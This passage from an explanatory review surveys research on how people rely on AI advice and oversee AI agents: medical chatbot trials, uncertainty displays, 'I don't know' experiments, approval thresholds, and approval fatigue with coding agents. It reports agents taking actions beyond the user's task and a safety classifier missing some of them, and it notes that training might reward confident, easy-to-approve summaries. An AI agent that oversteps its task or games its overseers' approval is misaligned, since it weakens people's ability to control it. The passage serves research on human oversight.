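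Doctors supplied both answer keys. Three revised the ten scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the combined list.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
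|---|---|---|
| AI models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| AI models playing patients and using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Across all four groups, 43% of people chose the best course of action, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

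Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where information was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Even if every correct answer had come from the chatbot, almost half of the participants who had received a relevant condition must have left it out of their answers.

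Participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they hardly filtered out the wrong ones. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap between people and models, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition. AI models playing the patients did not reproduce the human results, and their scores for naming conditions in the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants.

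In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an author of the trial answers the objection that the models were out of date by writing that studies of newer systems for patient triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. Several later studies test the models without human users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' respiratory questions, but that all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues from a partial replication of an earlier triage study that part of the measured failure comes from the format of the test, including how researchers present a case.

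*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examined the first step, where many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out details. In July 2026, the researchers gave three models scripted messages from imaginary patients. One patient first blamed food poisoning for their vomiting and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. In nine of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added an instruction to ask questions first, no model did this, but the models still did not reliably ask about the decisive facts.

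None of these tests can show whether the public now does better with chatbots, because the 2024 models also did well at naming conditions on their own. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) does involve human users, who prepare for a real medical appointment with an AI agent's help. Its three groups use the same agent with different instructions. This comparison can show which instructions work best, but it can't show whether the agent leaves people better informed than usual preparation would, because no group prepares in the usual way.

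## How is recognition of unresolved uncertainty tested?

Comprehension questions can be answered from the material, but a researcher testing ambiguity recognition needs questions that the material leaves open. The researcher also has to know why each question is open, because the right response depends on the reason.

### Sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | Example from a contract file | What would settle it |
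|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | An amendment has no signature page | Finding the page |
| Conflicting evidence | Two signed amendments with the same date set different notice periods | Asking the parties or a lawyer which one applies |
| Ambiguous request | The user asks the tool to "end the contract in June", which could mean giving notice in June or being free of the contract by then | Asking the user |
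| The model's own doubt | The tool gives only a 55% probability to a figure that is clearly legible in the contract | Opening the contract |

Missing evidence, conflicting evidence and ambiguous requests create unresolved uncertainty, which a tool's confidence may not reflect. The tool may assign a low probability to something the file settles, or a high probability to the 60-day notice period even though a signature page is missing. A user who relies only on the tool's confidence will therefore miss some open questions and worry about some settled ones.

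Researchers can create a gap in the evidence by removing part of a complete file. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests AI models in a similar way, by withholding the second half of a user's last message. A model passes if it points out the gap or asks a question. But some of the shortened messages still look complete. One asks for a three-month plan to address mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 failed because it wrote the plan without mentioning that information might be missing. The paper acknowledges that some items are borderline, since a cautious answer with conditions attached can be reasonable but receives no credit under yes-or-no scoring. The same can happen in a user study, so someone who knows the subject should check that the shortened file leaves the question open.

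Conflicting evidence is easier to create, but people don't always react to it. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries and user reviews of products, and said whether they had all the information they needed to decide. When a negative summary accompanied positive reviews, the odds of saying they had enough were about 60% lower than when both were negative. No other combination differed significantly from that baseline, including a positive summary with negative reviews. The question also measures whether participants feel they have too little information, which they could feel without noticing the conflict.

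### Test formats

The simplest format is a multiple-choice question whose right answer is that the material does not settle the matter. For the contract file with the unsigned amendment, the options might be "60 days", "90 days", "the documents do not settle this" and "I don't know". A study needs both of the last two options because "the documents do not settle this" is a claim about the file that the researcher can mark right or wrong, while "I don't know" may only mean that the user has not read far enough. Every question should include these two options, since including them only when the matter is unsettled would give the answer away. A follow-up question about which document would settle the matter helps to identify lucky guesses.

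Researchers can also ask participants to list the open points in their own words. This is closer to real work, where nobody supplies a list of options, but asking "what remains open?" still hints that something does. A less leading task is to have participants write a handover note for a colleague and see whether they mention the missing page. To score the notes, researchers need to list the genuine open points in advance and have two people check each note against that list independently. Suppose a file has three open points and a participant lists five, of which two are genuine. The participant has found two-thirds of the open points, but only 40% of the points they listed are genuine. A study should report both figures.

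Few participants may notice a problem unless prompted. In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people evaluated an AI assistant's recommendations. Six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a source. When almost nobody finds a problem, researchers can't tell whether one interface is better than another, so they dropped factual errors from the main study. These were mistakes rather than open questions, but the same difficulty applies to testing whether people recognise unresolved uncertainty.

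In a third format, participants mark the doubtful claim in the tool's output. A participant may correctly mark the sentence about the 60-day period but for the wrong reason, such as suspecting a typing error, so researchers should ask for a brief explanation. Marking works poorly for omissions, because if the tool's report leaves out an open question, there may be no sentence to mark.

Finally, participants can have the option to decline to answer. This measures suspension of judgment, which depends partly on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents and declining earns nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the expected gain from answering, in cents, is:

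10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only when p is above 50%, so anyone less sure than that should decline. If a wrong answer lost the participant 30 cents, the threshold would rise to 75%. A study that doesn't fine wrong answers gives participants no financial reason to decline, and a low rate of "I don't know" may reflect only that.

### Why a test needs settled questions

A test with only unresolved questions gives high scores to people who doubt everything. Suppose three users each review 20 contract files, of which ten settle the notice period and ten leave it unresolved.

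| User | Open files flagged | Settled files flagged | Files judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| H | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17 of 20 |
| J | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

On the open files alone, G gets a perfect score and looks better than H. The settled files show that G flags every file, even when nothing is wrong with it. At work, G would send colleagues looking for documents nobody needs, and they might soon stop taking G's warnings seriously.

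The total number of correct judgments can mislead too, because it depends on the mix of files. If only two of the 20 files were open, J would judge 18 correctly without recognising either open one. A study should separately report the share of open files flagged and the share of settled files flagged. Researchers can also calculate d′ from these two rates, as they do from acceptance rates.

Settled files should look as doubtful as open ones. If every open file has a missing page and every settled file is complete, a user can get full marks by counting pages. A better settled file might lack a page that doesn't matter, such as the last sheet of a price list, or contain an unsigned amendment and a later email in which both parties confirm they abandoned it. Open files are also likely to be rarer at work than in a study where they make up half the material. Participants who keep finding problems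 may become more watchful than usual, so a high score may overstate how much they would notice at work.

### The "I don't know" experiments

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on declining to answer, with five experiments and 3,132 participants. All participants were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants had access to AI advice.

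The researchers wanted advice that was almost always wrong, so that following it would not improve people's answers. They asked about details that rarely appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. More capable models did better. The researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, and all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly.

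In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From Study 1b onwards, the researchers showed prerecorded answers. Participants chose whether to see the advice in every study except Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers told some participants that they would gain 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one.

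Two of the researchers read all the answers. They counted blanks, statements such as "I don't know" and random typing as suspension of judgment, but treated a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. The table shows the average share of questions on which participants suspended judgment.

| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
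| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | (same study) | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | (same study) | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | (same study) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with access to AI suspended judgment far less often in every comparison, and the effect was about as large when the advice appeared unrequested. The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the groups with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions on which they would otherwise have suspended judgment.

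Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each question on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. Those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but got only 10% right, a gap of about 66 points. The comparison is rough because participants also gave a rating when they had declined to answer, but only a very large distortion could explain a gap of that size.

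People were more careful when money was at stake. Those who could ask for advice did so less often, for example on 4.5 rather than 5.3 of the six questions in Study 3. In all three studies with payments, people with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake (14% to 17%, compared with 7% to 11% when it was not). The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people more willing to suspend judgment, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. Stakes increased suspension in Study 3, both with and without AI, but the researchers found no significant evidence in any study that AI changed the effect of stakes.

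Participants declined to answer far too rarely, even with money at stake. Under the payment rule in Study 2, the average results imply a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions for people with AI and about 8 cents for people without it, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspension can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. This is fair if delegation is judged by its outcome, but participants had little way of knowing how bad the model was. The experiments are convincing evidence that available advice makes people more willing to answer, but weaker evidence that people were careless. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether suspension falls as far when advice is usually right.

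The experiments also do not measure ambiguity recognition. Every question had a true answer, so "I don't know" described the participant's knowledge rather than the state of the evidence. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments could not detect people who decline to answer too often. A participant who typed "I don't know" six times without reading the questions would have had the highest possible suspension score. Researchers would need to add questions with correct advice to study excessive declining, and questions that nobody could answer from the material to study ambiguity recognition.

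In Study 2, participants without AI or stakes suspended judgment on only 17% of questions, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier studies. The researchers worried that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. When they dropped the rating in Study 3, the figure was 32%. The studies recruited different people at different times, so the comparison does not prove that the rating caused the difference. To avoid this possible effect, researchers could collect confidence ratings from a separate group, or only after participants have finished all their decisions.

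### Confidence calibration

Confidence ratings are still useful because they show whether people know how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the model's own. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Chatbot users do not normally see this number and have to judge from the wording of the reply.

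The researchers showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers scored the participants' estimates and the models' confidence in two ways.

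Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose someone is 90% confident in ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% confident in another ten, of which five are right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The calibration error is the average gap, 0.20. A perfectly calibrated person would score zero.

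The other score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the person in the example has an AUC of about 0.55, so their ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

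The two scores can differ widely. Someone who knows that a model is right 55% of the time, and gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, has no calibration error but an AUC of 0.5. This person cannot tell which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models themselves. In one of its scenarios, a model's confidence is well calibrated and 25% of its answers are wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

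| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues call these shortfalls the discrimination gap and the calibration gap. The models' probabilities helped identify doubtful answers, but the explanations did not include that information. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the answers.

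A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident when a reply began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where, by chance, a participant had seen cautious wording on a low-confidence answer or confident wording on a high-confidence one. Both gaps were smaller in this subset, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. The experiment did not let them ask a colleague or open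 another document, as they could in an office.

The models are now old, and the questions were short with definite answers. The results therefore concern the models' own uncertainty and do not show whether better wording would help people notice that a file is incomplete.

### Showing users where the model is unsure

Most chatbot replies contain several claims, and the model may be more certain of some than of others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. The study gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with replies from an AI model that was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could click links in the replies or search the web before answering.

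The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole reply, displayed as a bar. The third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each reasoning step, and the last saw the reply with uncertain words shaded red. The text of the reply was the same for everyone.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
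|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Whole reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall than people who saw no uncertainty information (73.0% against 67.4%). They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the gap between the two rates hardly changed. The shading seems to have made people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell which were wrong. The smaller gap for the whole-reply score could be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between the groups.

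Scores for reasoning steps changed how people checked the answers. Participants who saw the scores clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Some may have relied on the diagram instead of checking. But their searches were better targeted: they searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. Checking less may do no harm if people skip the unnecessary checks, but in this study the better targeting did not produce more correct answers.

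Villavicencio and colleagues calculated and displayed uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between groups. They also left the model's scores uncorrected, although such scores are often too confident, because they wanted to test what current systems might show. Better scores could have led to better decisions. The shading reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, so a word may turn red because the model could have used a synonym, even if the underlying fact is secure.

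A plain reminder to verify AI advice may work as well as highlighting its uncertain words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with AI advice. One group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and another saw it followed by a fixed reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, but they also appeared to take less of the right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. Neither display significantly improved that balance on the bean jars.

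The reminder was the same for right and wrong advice, so it contained no information about which answers to doubt. If it helped, it probably did so by making people look more closely. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and a ten-minute experiment could not show whether they do.

How people check an output may also affect their opinion of the tool. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) studied cues such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. It argues that such cues motivate users to verify an answer and reports that verification improved the user experience. People who checked an answer by reading the AI agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless. This comparison alone does not show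 which method leads to better decisions.

### Tools that ask clarifying questions

When the user's request is ambiguous, the tool can ask what the user meant before it answers. This may settle the ambiguity, but Zheng and colleagues found that it can also make people less watchful afterwards. In their main experiment, 180 participants each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three fixed requirements, for example that a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and left three preferences open, such as whether the participant wanted to install the lock personally.

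For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the three preferences. The others received a recommendation straight away. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. Participants could find the mistake without outside knowledge by comparing the recommendation with the written task.

Participants who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in their behaviour.

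If the assistant had asked who should install the lock, people were more likely to accept a recommendation that missed the installation deadline than one with a mistake in a part of the task the assistant had not asked about. They were also less likely to name the deadline mistake in a follow-up request. The recommendation matched the preference they had just given, which may have made the installation look settled.

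The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving a more personal recommendation, because people who answered the questions got both. It also used planted mistakes, and users may respond differently to a question that the material leaves open. A researcher could test this with the contract file by having the tool ask what the user means by "end the contract in June" before it drafts the letter. Some participants would get a file with the unsigned amendment and others a file without it. If participants who answered the tool's question were less likely than those who weren't asked to report that the notice period was unresolved, clearing up the request would have distracted them from the gap in the evidence.

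## How is willingness to authorise a next step measured?

A user who notices that the contract file leaves the notice period open still has to decide what to do with the termination letter. The right decision depends on how likely the letter is to be valid, and on what the company gains if it is valid and loses if it isn't. A user can therefore be right that an output is probably sound and still be wrong to act on it.

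### The authorisation threshold

Let p be the probability that a step is sound, B the benefit if it is, and C the loss if it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. The average result of authorising the step is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Refusing gains and loses nothing, so authorising is better than refusing when this amount is above zero, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a valid letter saves the company £100,000 and an invalid one costs it £900,000 in damages and legal fees. The threshold is then 900,000/1,000,000, or 0.9. User C, who saw that the signature page was missing and sent the letter anyway, may have thought there was an 80% chance that the amendment didn't count. That estimate could be fair, but sending the letter at those odds loses £100,000 on average (0.8 × £100,000 − 0.2 × £900,000). If an invalid letter cost only £100,000, the threshold would be 0.5, and the same belief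 would justify sending it.

The user can also ask for the signature page. Suppose the page shows for certain whether the letter is valid, and the time and delay count as a loss of 20. The company then sends the letter only if it is valid, so the average result is p × B − 20. Asking is better than refusing when p is above 20/100, or 0.2. Asking is better than sending the letter unchecked when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p) × 900, is more than 20, meaning p is below about 0.978.

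| Probability that the letter is valid | Send | Ask first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −800 | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | −400 | 30 | 0 | Ask first |
| 0.80 | −100 | 60 | 0 | Ask first |
| 0.95 | 50 | 75 | 0 | Ask first |
| 0.99 | 90 | 79 | 0 | Send |

Asking is the best choice over most of the range because its penalty is small compared with the loss it can prevent. If the penalty were more than 90, asking would never be the best choice.

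Real checks can miss problems. If asking exposed only 80% of invalid letters and never stopped a valid one, it would be the best choice only when the letter's probability of being valid was between about 0.71 and 0.97. Below 0.71, the user should refuse, because too many invalid letters would pass the check.

High willingness to authorise is not a success in itself. Suppose 90 of 100 letters are valid. Someone who sends all 100 gains 9,000 on the valid letters and loses 9,000 on the other 10, which is no better than refusing every letter. Someone who asks first every time gains 7,000.

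### Which answers to offer

A yes-or-no question records these decisions badly. At work, two careful people who put the chance that the letter is valid at 80% and 95% would both ask for the signature page. If they can choose only "send" or "don't send" in a study, the first should choose "don't send" and the second "send". The researcher would record a disagreement even though both would do the same thing at work, and could not distinguish the first person from someone who thinks the letter is almost certainly invalid.

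A better question offers three answers: send the letter, ask for more evidence, or refuse. People who ask for evidence should say what they want to see, since last year's invoices, for example, would not settle the notice period. Asking also needs to carry a penalty, such as a short wait or the loss of part of a bonus. Without a penalty, asking every time is never worse than the alternatives, and a habit like user D's would earn full marks.

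The wording matters too, because "ask" can mean seeking more evidence or seeking permission. In many AI agents (systems that act through tools such as email, payments or a command line), an "ask" setting makes the agent request the user's permission. This returns the decision to the user but doesn't necessarily provide new evidence. An answer such as "get the signature page before deciding" avoids the confusion.

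### Intentions, paid choices and approvals

The easiest method is to ask people what they would do. It can cover steps too dangerous to stage, but people may describe how they would like to behave rather than how they would. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

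Intentions can also leave the actual decision open. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found this in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In a third group, a model decided which actions to refer to the user.

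The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked them about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199 (67%). The group that decided on every action approved 96 of 238 (40%). Part of this difference is due to selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request. But even including the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 148 of 245 (60%) went ahead in the group that set rules.

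Yan therefore argues that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". The experiment can't show why people who had set rules approved more. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because an action counted as going too far if the task didn't call for it, even if the user would have welcomed it. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The day was also simulated, so nobody's money or messages were at risk.

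Paying participants according to their decisions lets the researcher set the threshold. A study could pay 10 cents for each valid letter sent, deduct 90 cents for each invalid one and charge 2 cents for a check. These amounts are in the same proportions as those in the contract example, so the thresholds are the same. If participants also estimate the chance that each letter is valid, the researcher can separate two causes of a bad decision. A participant who sends a letter they think is 80% likely to be valid is using too low a threshold, while one who sends it because they are 99% sure, although the file doesn't settle whether it is valid, has misjudged the evidence. As with confidence ratings, the researcher should collect these estimates only after the decisions.

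Paid choices are a weak imitation of real liability. Researchers usually deduct losses from a bonus rather than from a participant's own money, so participants who have used up their bonus can't lose any more. Approvals at work have real consequences, but researchers seldom know which ones were warranted.

### Reversibility, responsibility and the default button

A step that can be undone needs less certainty. If the company could withdraw the letter the same day, so that an invalid one cost 50 instead of 900, sending would be better than refusing at probabilities above about 0.33. Asking first would be the best choice only between 0.2 and 0.6. Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues reported similar reasoning. Of these, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled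 or isolated environment. The researchers recommend that permission requests make it clearer whether an action can be undone. A test question should also make this clear, or participants will each make their own assumption.

People may also weigh only the part of the loss they expect to bear. Suppose an invalid letter costs the company 900, but the employee sees the damage to their own position as equivalent to 100 and values finishing the job at 100. The employee's threshold is then 0.5, while the company's is 0.9. An employee who is 80% sure would reasonably send the letter, even though this is a bad decision for the company. Expecting the legal department to catch any mistake also lowers the employee's threshold. Researchers should therefore tell participants who bears the loss and whether anyone will review the decision.

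The default option can affect the results because some participants don't make an active choice. Someone who presses Enter without reading will authorise the step if "approve" is preselected, but will appear cautious if "refuse" is. An experiment should leave all the buttons unselected, vary their order and make requesting a check as easy as approving.

Participants also need enough information to judge the step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and computer files. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup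 script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such an approval shows how readily someone says yes, but not whether they can recognise a bad step.

### Approval rates in deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

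Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions partly supports this interpretation, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users caught more mistakes. In a sample of interruptions that Claude classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and stepped in when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

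The increase in automatic approval may have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and some may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start.

Users who still receive permission prompts rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. But plans may also need changing more often, and users may reject one to ask for a revision.

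People with the same approval rate can differ completely in judgment. When dangerous requests are rare, approving or refusing all of them barely changes the rate. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the difference is one percentage point.

| | Careful reviewer | Habitual approver |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 990 | 960 of 990 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
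| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A log that records only approvals can't distinguish these two people. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous, for example by planting some. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a planted dangerous command, only 14% refused it.

The problem persists when researchers follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten such changes. They approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews.

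Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog pushed them to approve, or they approved out of habit. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to say about it. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

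The changes did not get smaller over time, so their size does not explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything either, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if that quality had improved.

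### The approver's workload

Approvers may also judge badly because they have too much to do at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user, while trying to finish a task, must also grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and foresee their consequences. To do this well, the user has to follow a long and fast-changing record of plans, commands and results. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

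In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice, so they are less prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat hasty approvals as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. This would resemble the effect of thumbs-up ratings on chatbots.

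They recommend requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, grouping related actions for review, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. They also want organisations to ensure that the person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections themselves:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt.
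- **Better explanations and records will solve the problem.** They agree in part, but reply that tired users seldom study explanations closely, and that no display can fix a badly organised job.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences can't ensure it if the users no longer judge carefully.

The argument is strongest on the number of demands, which anyone can observe in the work. The claim that overseeing agents erodes people's skills is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from other uses of automation or from self-reports. In Yan's study, people who set rules received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on every action, yet they approved a larger share of the actions that went beyond the task. This complicates the link between workload and approval,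 though a session of about 11 minutes can't show the effect of months of requests.

Anthropic's alternative is to take most approvals away from the user. In its report on autonomy, the company argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people need to be able to monitor the agent and intervene. In August 2026, it began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The user has to step in if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

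This reduces the number of decisions but doesn't fully answer the concern about skills, since people who approve less may also know less about what the agent is doing. In an earlier test, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it advises against replacing careful human review where the stakes are high.

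The workload also affects how far a researcher can generalise from an experiment. A participant whose only job is to review letters can give each one full attention. An employee who has to end the contract by Friday while answering other requests from the same agent may approve a letter that the participant would have questioned. A researcher could measure the effect of the extra work by giving two groups the same letters and having only one group carry out the rest of the task.

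## Do people who approve an agent's work know whether it is right?

An approval log does not show what people knew about the work they approved. Two research programmes from 2026 examined this by comparing people's judgments with mistakes the researchers had identified, one with a coding agent and the other with a web-browsing agent. Many organisations depend on this kind of review. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study by Pan and colleagues found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

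### Three kinds of oversight

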